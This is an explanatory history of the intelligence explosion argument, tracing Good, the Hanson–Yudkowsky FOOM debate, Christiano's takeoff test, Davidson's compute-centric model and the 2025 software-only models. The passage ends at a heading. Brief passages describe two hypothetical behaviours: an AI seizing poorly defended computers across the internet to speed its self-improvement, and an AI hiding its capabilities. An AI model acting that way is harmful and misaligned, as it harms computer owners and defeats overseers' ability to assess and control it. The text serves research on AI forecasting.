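# The intelligence explosion argument from I. J. Good (1965) to the software-only models of 2025 and 2026

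## 1965 to 2013: Good's argument, the FOOM debate and Yudkowsky's call for growth curves

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress caused by AI improving AI. Some authors reserve the term for growth that would reach infinity in finite time, but most of the early writers in this history use it more loosely, for progress that becomes very fast by human standards. The mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps make better AI, which then contributes more. This can mean one program rewriting its own code, or a series of systems, each of which helps people build the next.

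How far the loop improves an AI system depends on how much each round adds. Suppose the first round makes the system 10% better at AI research, and it uses that extra ability in the second round. If the gains keep halving, to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the system never gets more than about 21% better than it was at the start. If every round adds another 10%, progress is exponential. If the percentage gains keep growing, progress is faster than exponential. The length of each round also matters. Even a steady 10% gain becomes explosive if each round takes, say, half as long as the one before.

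### Good's argument and its missing premise

In 1951 Alan Turing thought that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*), but no one had yet spelled out why. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, proposed a mechanism in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). He imagined putting a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, and wrote that at this point an "explosion" would "clearly occur".

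The most widely quoted version came six years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It takes up one paragraph of a paper that is mostly about how brains work. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations of the passage often omit this condition, though *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, includes it.

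Good also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). He was wrong, but his error about when the first ultraintelligent machine would arrive is no evidence either way about what such a machine would do next.

The weak step in Good's argument is the one he marked "unquestionably". His premises establish that the machine could design a better machine, but not how much better. If the gains halve every round, each machine still designs a better one, as Good requires, but progress stalls. This happens if improvements get harder to find faster than the designers get better at finding them. The philosopher David Chalmers later stated the missing premise as a "proportionality thesis", which Yudkowsky (2013) quotes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*: among systems of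 a certain class, an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems that they can design. Something close to Good's conclusion follows if the thesis is true, but the thesis is an empirical claim about how hard AI design is, which no definition of ultraintelligence can settle.

Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic probability theory, gave an early toy model of the explosive case in 1985. Suppose that AI takes 2 years to double in ability. The improved AI does research twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 1 year, the one after that six months, and so on:

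2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. In continuous form, ability I grows as dI/dt = cI², where c is a constant. One factor of I gives ordinary compound growth, and the other reflects the researchers' extra speed. The solution goes to infinity at time 1/(cI₀), where I₀ is the starting ability.

Physical limits would stop the growth long before it became infinite, so the four years need not be taken literally. The calculation depends on the second doubling being no harder than the first. If each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, the extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra speed, and doublings keep arriving every two years. If each takes three times as much, the gaps between doublings grow.

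### The FOOM debate: Yudkowsky's side

In late 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), debated the intelligence explosion on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts, along with some from earlier in 2008, guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller, and the transcript of a second round they held in person in 2011. "Foom" is a sound effect for something going up all at once. Yudkowsky claimed that an AI would at some point make a fast, local jump in capability and end up far smarter than anything else around. By "fast" he meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", as quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later look back at the predictions.

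Yudkowsky distinguished between the process that makes improvements and the thing it improves. Natural selection builds better amoebas, but the amoebas do almost nothing to change natural selection. People accumulate science, but with the same sort of brain that the first farmers had. On this view, a nearly constant optimiser has produced results at an accelerating rate because discoveries lead to other discoveries. An AI that could rewrite itself down to the machine code would have no constant part. Yudkowsky therefore thought it was a mistake to extend a graph of economic output over time past that point. He thought output should be plotted against the amount of optimisation going in, which would also change as the AI improved itself.

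Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) describes three sources of sudden jumps. In a cascade, one change makes the next more likely, as when farming led to trade, trade to records of debt, and those records to writing. In a cycle, the output of a process becomes its input, as in a nuclear chain reaction. An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. Insights have often led to other insights, but nobody can repeat Newton's step to get a calculus that is twice as powerful.

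In *Recursion, Magic* (2008), Yudkowsky discusses recursion, where the improver itself gets better. Neither of his two examples led to runaway improvement. One was an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. If running it on itself lets it get 20% more done in the same time, it can use that time to find a few further speed-ups, which bring the total gain to 24%, then 24.8%. The total levels off at 25% because each gain yields only a fifth of itself in the next round. The other example was EURISKO, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s. It used rules of thumb, including rules for inventing new rules, which it could apply to themselves. EURISKO became champion at a war game called Traveller without having played a human before. Then it ran out of useful changes to make to itself, and Lenat couldn't get it to improve further.

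Yudkowsky thought EURISKO's problem was a lack of insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. He may have been right, but one commenter asked what evidence there was that insight helps with creating intelligence in particular. The question was fair, since the whole argument depends on that claim.

Yudkowsky took the boldest step in *Hard Takeoff* (2008). A bond that pays a fixed return gives the straight line y = mt, where m is the rate of return. If the payments are reinvested in more bonds, the equation becomes dy/dt = my, whose solution is the exponential y = e^(mt). Yudkowsky argued that if a whole chain of such processes feeds back into itself, it should either peter out quickly or go FOOM, and that a takeoff would look smooth and gradual to people only under "an exactly right law of diminishing returns". He also described how an AI that was improving itself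 slowly might suddenly speed up, by taking over poorly defended computers across the internet or legally renting a great deal of computing power. If 10,000 times the hardware made it only 10 times faster at improving itself, that would still be a large speed-up, and every later improvement to its code would run on all that hardware.

Readers challenged Yudkowsky's keyhole argument. One pointed out that m in the bond equation can take any value, so the equation doesn't distinguish fast growth from slow. Another, Phil, noted that Yudkowsky had ruled out any quantitative prediction of the trajectory, and objected that he then couldn't allow a foom of an hour or a day while excluding one of six months. Yudkowsky replied that working out exactly where an asteroid will go is a different problem from estimating the size of the keyhole it must pass through to hit the Earth. He considered human timescales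 a small target in a large space. Phil answered that people aim at that target, because humans do all the work on the AI at the start, possibly for many years, and it continues to depend on a human economy for its parts. This seems right for at least the early part of the curve, which depends heavily on human speeds, while the keyhole argument requires a curve unrelated to them.

### Hanson's side, and what they actually disagreed about

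Hanson asked his readers to imagine themselves as venture capitalists considering a firm named UberTool. The firm plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the main improvements to itself, and enter the market only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. Tools have always helped to make tools, but by his count, bursts of mutual improvement had changed the growth rate of the world economy no more than three times in history.

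Douglas Engelbart had come close to trying this. In 1962 he proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. His team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he could have travelled forward in time to see modern software. He argued that most tools need a few key insights plus "thousands of small insights", which only a large community of builders and users can accumulate, and that a single AI or a small team of AIs would face the same problem.

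In Yudkowsky's view, the mouse wasn't recursive enough. In *Recursion, Magic* he guessed that a computer gave Engelbart's team a 10% advantage on some problems, while people still did most of the work of designing the next computer. He thought things might have gone differently if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. Hanson asked whether he thought an office worker with modern tools was only 10% more productive than one in 1950. Yudkowsky answered that only gains that go back into making better tools count, and that gains in office work don't. This is a good reply, but it makes the dispute depend on the share of a productivity gain that flows into the next one, and neither man had a figure for that.

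Some readers had objected that chip engineers already use computers, so progress in chips must already be recursive. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky suggested measuring the effect by giving Intel's engineers computers from 1998 and seeing how much development of the next generation of chips slowed down, then giving them sealed computers from 2018 and seeing how much it sped up. He granted that he couldn't say what would happen. In the comments, Hanson objected to how Yudkowsky used the word "recursion". He argued that if adding recursion means changing the growth equation from y = F(t) to dy/dt = F(y), then it is an open question which AIs would do that, and it makes no sense to call Engelbart insufficiently recursive, because an equation either has the extra derivative or doesn't.

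Hanson also argued from history. The arrival of humans, then farming, then industry each made growth much faster, by jumps of similar size, and he used this pattern both to estimate the next jump and to test Yudkowsky's theory. If changes to the optimiser itself drive history, writing and science should coincide with the big accelerations, and Hanson thought they fitted badly. Few early farmers could write, and what people wrote didn't help with farming. Scientific thinking appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. Yudkowsky protested that Hanson was reading too much into him, and said that writing came after farming, which had first produced surpluses, then cities and specialists. Hanson asked why, if past speed-ups weren't tied to changes of this kind, anyone should expect the next such change to bring one. Yudkowsky said it hadn't occurred to him to derive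 predictions like that, and he doubted that "capability growth rate" was a single measurable quantity across biology and economics. Hanson had the better of this exchange, because a theory that makes no predictions about the past can't draw much support from it.

Hanson also expected a fast transition. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson's extrapolation gave the world economy a doubling time of between a month and a year, which is slower than Yudkowsky's weeks or hours but far faster than anything in the historical record. They disagreed more deeply about locality, meaning whether one project could pull ahead of everyone else or the whole economy would speed up together.

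Hanson listed factors that affect locality, or how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or when earlier wins bring in resources for later ones. It stays smaller when information leaks and when firms share standards or buy from each other. He thought farming and industry had produced less lopsided outcomes than the origin of life because information had come to leak much more easily. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and added a few, chiefly how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input. He also rejected the idea that many minds add up to one big one. In *Hard Takeoff*, he wrote that four chimpanzees don't make a human, and that a thousand scientists who have between them read every paper in a field are not the same as one mind that has read them all. Hanson never put the chance of a local FOOM at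 zero, but he later complained in *How Different AGI Software* that the scenario got too much attention for its importance.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Both men had argued by historical comparison, with very little mathematics. In 2010 the researcher Anders Sandberg surveyed models of technological speed-up and found a "notable lack" of any that showed how an intelligence explosion could occur. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky tried to set out what such a model would have to contain. His central idea is returns on cognitive reinvestment. Someone invests in more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and the investment yields cognitive labour, which is then used to build larger, faster or better-designed minds. The open problem is how much additional cognitive labour each round of investment yields.

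He used the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942, as an example. Each splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, some of which split further atoms. The average number of further fissions that each fission causes is called k. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi correctly calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of his pile of uranium and graphite. At k = 1.0006, the neutron count doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the pile down.

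The reaction grew slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons come late, from the decay of fission products. Without them k would have been 0.9946, which is below the threshold. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on both the return on each cycle and the time a cycle takes. Researchers did not try to measure cycle time for AI until 2026. Yudkowsky stressed that he was not arguing by analogy. An AI that wanted to improve would look for ways around whatever was slowing it down, whereas uranium does not push the control rod back out, so he classed the problem as one of economics.

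He then described what the world would look like for different values of k:

- **An intelligence fizzle**, with k below 1. Most search problems need exponentially more work for each further step of improvement, so an AI that invests work w gets back log(w), and reinvesting gives log(w + log(w)). For w of a million, in base-10 logarithms, the first round returns 6 and the second 6.0000026. Life goes on much as before.
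- **An intelligence combustion**, with k slightly above 1. AI gradually takes over more of the world's thinking and growth moves to a faster exponential. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, and noted that Hanson hadn't confirmed it.
- **An intelligence explosion**, with k well above 1 on short cycles. The AI rewrites its software or acquires more servers, and has no need to wait for new chip factories.

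The evidence he gathered doesn't favour any one of these. In chess, exponentially more computing power gives a fixed program only linear gains in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, which suggests a fizzle. Yet software had improved faster than hardware. By Yudkowsky's figures, Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov, ran at 11.8 billion operations a second and had a rating of around 2,700, while Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 at 2.4 billion operations a second.

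Yudkowsky's main evidence against diminishing returns was hominid evolution. It did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and people get far more than four times as much out of their intelligence as chimpanzees do, with about four times the cortex. He called his own version of this argument "incredibly oversimplified". It is also evidence about natural selection, which works very differently from a team of AI researchers. Another example on his list suggested that science does have diminishing returns, since the number of papers grows exponentially while the world arguably changed no more from 1970 to 2010 than from 1930 to 1970. Later studies measured diminishing returns in research.

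Yudkowsky spent longest on Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If human engineers double computing speed in 18 months and then run on the faster computers themselves, the next doubling takes 9 months and the one after that takes 4.5. Computing speed would become infinite after 36 months in total. This is Solomonoff's sum with a different first term. Yudkowsky didn't believe the number, but he thought there was "an important hint" in it.

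Yudkowsky once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why Moore's Law should keep the same pace after machines became a billion times more powerful than a brain. Kurzweil suggested that chips might get harder to design at the same rate as the designers got smarter, but Yudkowsky saw no reason why they should. The disagreement is partly about method. Forecasters who take the "outside view" extend the observed trend and distrust explanations of its causes. The economist Robert Lucas had warned in the 1970s that observed regularities can break when the conditions behind them change, and replacing the engineers would be a large change. Minds running a million times faster than ours would experience as much time as passed between Socrates and Turing in about 21 hours, so it is hard to believe that they would still need 18 months to produce the next chip.

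Yudkowsky concluded that no single law covers returns on thinking, and that picking a favourite historical curve was hopeless. He thought it better to build a causal model that fits all the historical cases at once, such as one that treats chess strength as a function of computing power and programmers' cumulative hours of work. He proposed that each side in the debate write down its return-on-investment curve and say which past observations would rule it out.

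He did not produce such a curve for AI or estimate k, and he put the date of an explosion among the things that people would like to know but probably can't. A more important gap is in his argument that any regular increase in difficulty steep enough to prevent an explosion would wrongly imply that human engineers should have made less than exponential progress on computer chips. That is true if the amount of engineering stays constant, but he himself noted that Intel had put in exponentially more money and researcher-hours. Suppose that each doubling of total effort produces only half a doubling of chip speed. If effort keeps doubling at regular intervals, chip speed still grows exponentially. But if the chips do the research, so that the pace of research rises only as fast as chip speed, then chip speed grows linearly and there is no explosion.

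In the same list, computing power doubled in less time than Intel's spending did. The true figure would therefore be more than one doubling of computing power per doubling of spending, which would favour Yudkowsky. He did not calculate this ratio for chips, and he had no figures to calculate it for AI software.

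## 2018 to 2023: Christiano's gradual takeoff and Davidson's compute-centric model

Yudkowsky had asked each side to write down a growth curve. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a simpler test based on how long world output takes to double. He expected output to double over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubled. People who expect a fast takeoff think the one-year doubling, or something much more abrupt, will come before any such four-year period is complete.

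"Slow" is a misleading name for Christiano's position. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), which means growth of a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. Christiano also argued that a slow takeoff means AI changes the world sooner, because weaker systems would transform it before the most powerful ones arrived. Yudkowsky replied that the changes come sooner only relative to superintelligence, and that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the big effects at a later date.

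Christiano's main argument is that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, so it tends to come first, and that a somewhat worse version of a world-changing AI would still have almost as big an impact. He thought this pattern had held up very well historically, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He also argued that if someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could probably have raised half as much, trained an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and made enormous profits for six months.

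Christiano applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. He agreed that AI would help to develop better AI and that this would lead to runaway growth, but he expected AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it. In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, he described a system that doubles the speed of the whole field of AI research. It might take another six months to double the speed again, then three months, and so on. This is close to Solomonoff's series from 1985, but Christiano's version starts with people and AI doing the research together, and the early doublings take long enough for everyone to notice.

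Yudkowsky had pointed to the leap from chimpanzees to humans. Christiano answered that natural selection had not been optimizing chimpanzees for science or technology, so there could easily have been simple changes that made them much better at both. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, and would pick up such gains along the way.

### The 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky thought this answer missed what the human case shows about intelligence. Natural selection shaped human brains for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, yet the same brains could also build nuclear plants. So some brain designs are only a small step from a chimpanzee's but far more general. He granted that the curve might look somewhat different when people are aiming for generality, but he saw no reason to assume that it would pass through an AI with most of the depth of a human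 mind and a tenth of the practical impact.

He returned to the nuclear reactor analogy to discuss self-improvement, saying that there is "a very huge gap in output behavior" between a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001. He also objected to the word "before", since a mediocre self-improver might come first by only a month, or an hour.

Yudkowsky also objected to using world output as the test. He expected regulation to hold back useful AI far more than dangerous AI. A company might have the technology for a true self-driving car and still be waiting for approval when a more powerful system ended the world. An AI with bad intentions might also hide how capable it was. In either case, world output would stay on trend until the end, even if AI had been improving smoothly. I think this is a weakness in using output as the measure, though it doesn't show that AI progress would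 be sudden.

Alexander found the reactor comparison confusing, because nothing in AI research corresponds to neutrons leaking away. He also pointed out that the loop had arguably already started with Codex, an early AI tool that helped programmers write code. Yudkowsky's sudden takeoff would then require a long stretch in which better AI hardly helps with research, followed by a huge jump. Alexander thought such a specific prediction needed specific evidence. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

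Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a prediction they disagreed on, since both expected steady growth until quite late. They eventually bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Yudkowsky thought AI was a little more likely to win soon than Christiano did. By July 2026 AI systems were getting full marks, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. But fast progress in one subject is compatible with either view of takeoff.

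### A law of motion for ideas

The dispute about thresholds is easier to judge with an equation. Economists who study growth often write the production of new ideas as

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, such as the number of transistors that fit on a chip, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant that sets the overall pace. λ (lambda) is how much faster research goes when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work. β (beta) is how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

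If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers keeps technology growing by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, they add the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage falls. When β is above 0, steady exponential growth requires more and more researchers, and technology doubles λ/β times for each doubling of their number.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) studied research effort and productivity across industries, products and firms, and found that ideas were getting harder to find everywhere they looked. Doubling chip density at the usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

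Whether the 18-fold increase in researchers counts against an intelligence explosion depends on how much progress it produced. An 18-fold increase is a little over four doublings. If chip density doubled every two years over roughly four decades, it doubled about 20 times, or nearly five times for each doubling of researchers. With λ at 1, β would be only about 0.2. Yudkowsky's Moore's Law argument omits this ratio, which supports his conclusion. Progress can accelerate even as ideas get much harder to find, at least if researchers are the only thing that chip progress needs.

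The equation supports Yudkowsky's reactor comparison less well. If L includes both people and AI systems, and the AI's contribution grows with A, progress speeds up smoothly as AI goes from doing a tenth of the research to half and then nearly all of it. The ratio λ/β determines whether progress keeps accelerating after that, a condition that became central to the 2025 models. But the ratio describes how hard the research is, and a slightly better AI doesn't raise it from 0.999 to 1.001. A sudden jump would require the AI's own contribution to go abruptly from almost nothing to more than that of all the human researchers, so Yudkowsky's case for one depends on his chimpanzee comparison.

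Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, had already put automation into this kind of model. They split research into many tasks, some of which machines can do, and assumed that the tasks are complements, so doing a lot of one can't make up for doing little of another. Progress then depends on the slowest tasks, or as they put it, on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Economists have long known this effect in the wider economy as Baumol's cost disease.

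In Aghion and colleagues' model, automating some research tasks once gives a one-time boost but leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged, as long as ideas keep getting harder to find. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, the long-run growth rate is higher, because the same number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. If machines take over every task, the stock of ideas can become infinite in finite time. They call this a "Type II" explosion, as opposed to "Type I", where growth rates rise without limit but stay finite at every date.

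Their result changes if tasks can substitute for each other slightly more easily. Suppose machines do half of the tasks in research and half of those in the production of goods, and β is ½. A Type II explosion then occurs if a 1% improvement in ideas raises output by more than half a percent, with capital and labour held fixed. So whether an explosion requires automating every task depends on how well one kind of work can substitute for another, and we can't determine that for AI research from historical data on chips.

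### Davidson's model, step by step

Tom Davidson wrote *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. He estimates how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to automate the tasks and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. Davidson says the choice of 20% is fairly arbitrary.

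He measures progress in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If new algorithms need half as many operations to train an equally good model, effective compute doubles. For the largest training run,

effective compute = software × computing power per dollar × dollars spent.

Davidson's median guess was that training AGI, by which he meant AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks, would take 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. The largest training run he cited had used about 3 × 10^24. He took his range for this requirement from Bio Anchors, an earlier forecasting framework, and considered it highly uncertain.

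Davidson guessed that full automation would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, a gap of four orders of magnitude, though he thought anything from one to eight was plausible. The evidence is thin and conflicting. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. Human brains suggest a smaller gap. A 10% larger brain goes with about 5 extra IQ points, so by what he calls heroic extrapolation, a brain ten times larger would add about 120 points, and the gap would be one or two orders of magnitude. But if AI has to train on tasks that last for months to automate everything, the gap could be more than five orders of magnitude.

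**Rising investment.** Davidson expected investors to "wake up" to AI's value at some point, and his best guess was when AI could automate about 6% of tasks. After that, he expected world spending on AI chips to double about every three years, and the share of those chips used for the largest training run to triple every year until it hit a ceiling.

Davidson applied the economists' law of motion to both hardware and software research, with separate estimates for each. Each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research had produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar, much like the ratio for chip density above. For software, he estimated only about 1.25 doublings, from much less reliable data. With investment alone, effective compute would grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first and 0.4 later, so crossing the gap would take about eight years.

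The full model then lets AI speed up its own development. At each step it calculates the effective compute in the largest training run and which tasks AI can do, then adds AI labour to hardware research, software research and the rest of the economy. That raises the next step's effective compute. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website where readers can run the model with their own inputs.

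If AI automates a share x of research tasks, the pace of research rises by a factor of between 1/(1−x) and 1/(1−x)³. The lower figure comes from people concentrating on the remaining tasks. The higher one adds the effect of unlimited AI workers on the automated tasks. Automating 20% of tasks therefore speeds up research by about 1.2 to 2 times, and automating 75% speeds it up by 4 to 64 times. This initial boost fades as ideas get harder to find. Most of the acceleration comes near full automation, which produces some of the suddenness Yudkowsky expected without any jump in what AI can do.

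Modeling investment more carefully lengthened Davidson's best-guess takeoff from 8 years to about 12, and including automation shortened it to about 5. He then ran 10,000 simulations with different inputs. The table shows the results in years, along with his own odds after adjusting for what the model leaves out.

| Time from 20% to 100% automation | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
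| Simulations, whole economy | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Simulations, AI software and hardware research | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| Davidson's odds, whole economy | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |
| Davidson's odds, AI software and hardware research | 1 | 5 | 25 |

Takeoff looks slower for AI research because AI may be able to automate it earlier, so the measured period starts sooner. Davidson's median date for full automation of the economy was 2043. He thought superintelligence would probably follow within a year, mainly because AI would by then be doing most of the software research.

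In the model's median results, world output is doubling every 8.4 years at five years before full automation, every 2.4 years at two years before, and every 0.7 years at one year before. By rough interpolation, output grows about 80% in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, so it just misses Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, even though AI improves continuously in the model. Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous but still not something you would want to ski down.

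### What moves the answer, and what has dated

The two inputs that mattered most were the compute needed for AGI and the size of the gap. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from about 10^36 operations to 10^31, the median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7, and the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2033. If AGI is easier to build, the gap is probably smaller, and developers can cross more of it just by using a larger share of the world's chips. The third most important input was λ, the penalty for doing research in parallel, followed by the returns to software research.

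For a fixed AGI requirement, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but also makes AGI arrive sooner, because useful AI arrives earlier and has longer to help with the research. Christiano's claim that slower takeoff means faster progress therefore holds in calendar time too in Davidson's model, which answers part of Yudkowsky's objection.

The most basic criticism of the model is that it assumes its most important premise, that enough compute would have produced AGI with the ideas of 2020. If AGI needs a new kind of algorithm, the gap that Davidson measures may not exist. The model also leaves out training data and the time it takes to put AI to use, and Davidson calls its assumptions about investment "hacky". Its equations can't produce a sudden jump around human level worth more than ten years of earlier progress, though he gave such a jump about a 6% chance. In the other direction, AI took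 decades to get from beginner to champion in chess and Go, which makes a three-year takeoff across most of the economy look fast.

Trent Kannegieter reviewed the report and gave Davidson five arguments for longer timelines, which Davidson encouraged him to publish. A later comment on Davidson's post about the work, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, called the model "still (unfortunately) the world's best model of AGI takeoff". That seems fair. Its inputs are often guesses, but readers can see and change each one.

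Several of Davidson's inputs are now badly out of date. In 2023 he put yearly investment in AI software and hardware in the tens of billions of dollars. Nvidia alone had revenue of $115.8 billion in one quarter of 2026, about 93% of it from data centres, as Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). Davidson's initial growth rates for chip spending and computing power per dollar imply that the computing power bought each year would double about every 18 months. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) puts the actual doubling time since 2024 at nine months.

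Davidson's assumption about software progress has dated most. He assumed that software efficiency had been doubling every 2.5 years, and called this conservative because most measurements in particular fields gave doubling times of one or two years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated gains of about sixfold a year, or a doubling about every five months. Over six years, Davidson's rate multiplies effective compute by about 5, and the later estimate multiplies it by more than 40,000. The two estimates may not measure quite the same thing, but over that period they differ by almost four orders of magnitude, which is about as large as the gap between 20% and 100% automation in Davidson's best guess.

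## 2025: models that hold hardware fixed and let only software improve

Davidson's 2023 model let spending, chips and software all grow together. By 2025 much of the argument had narrowed to software alone. New chip factories take years to build, so a feedback loop that runs through hardware is slow however good the AI is at designing chips. But a company can run better software almost immediately on the chips it already has, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* A software-only loop therefore avoids the objection, often made by sceptics, that nobody could make hardware fast enough for an explosion.

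The 2025 models therefore cover the case where AI takes over all AI research while the stock of compute stays the same. "Software" includes every other source of progress, such as algorithms, training data, fine-tuning and the tools built around a model. In practice, companies would keep buying chips, so holding compute fixed makes an explosion harder to produce in the models. The fixed-compute case also matters for policy, because many proposals for governing AI rely on tracking chips, and a software-only explosion could happen without new ones.

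### The condition for progress to speed up

Using the same law of motion as before, with S for the level of software and L for research labour, the growth rate of software is

(1/S) dS/dt = δ L^λ S^(−β)

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of compute, then software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. L is then proportional to S, so the growth rate is proportional to

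S^(λ−β)

Progress speeds up if r = λ/β is above 1, stays exponential if r is exactly 1, and slows down if r is below 1. If r stayed above 1 forever, software would become infinite in finite time, as in Solomonoff's series. The 2025 papers don't predict that, and most of them use "explosion" for a period of accelerating progress that ends as software nears its limits.

When effort and software both grow steadily, r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. This definition applies whether humans or AI supply the effort, so researchers can estimate r before AI does any of the research.

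Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the threshold with a sum like Solomonoff's. If each doubling of efficiency takes three times as much research as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5. If each takes 1.5 times as much, they take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

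Even a loop that is slowing down can produce a lot of progress. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software therefore becomes about 30 times better in under a year. If r is 3, those four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

### What human research suggests about r

The best data come from chess. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimated r for Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure the gain from every update. The estimate was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so r could be slightly above 1 but is more likely below it. Epoch measured research effort by the number of tests run on proposed changes to the program. This measure is closer to a count of experiments than of researchers, so it is poorly suited to estimating what extra thinking could do with a fixed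 budget for experiments.

Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software were higher: 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems and 1.1 for linear programming. But each is based on comparing a single average rate of progress with a count of people publishing in the field, and none is significantly different from 1. The image recognition figure also measures training efficiency, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently the trained models run.

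Eth and Davidson raised these figures to a best guess of about 1 to 4, because the figures leave out improvements made after the main training run and most gains in what AI can do. They then lowered this estimate to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical progress had happened while researchers' compute was growing. They thought an explosion was "at least decently likely" if compute were fixed, but weren't confident either way.

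Their main answer to the worry about experiments was that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. If a new algorithm can train a model of GPT-3's size on a laptop, anyone with a laptop can run experiments at that scale. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. And a very large AI workforce could choose experiments more carefully, catch bugs before each run, and stop the run once the result was clear.

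Training time is a separate problem, since a training run can take months. Eth and Davidson proposed using part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, a company can train its next model in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. They thought training time would delay an explosion but not prevent it, as long as each run was somewhat shorter than the last.

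### Davidson and Houlden's model

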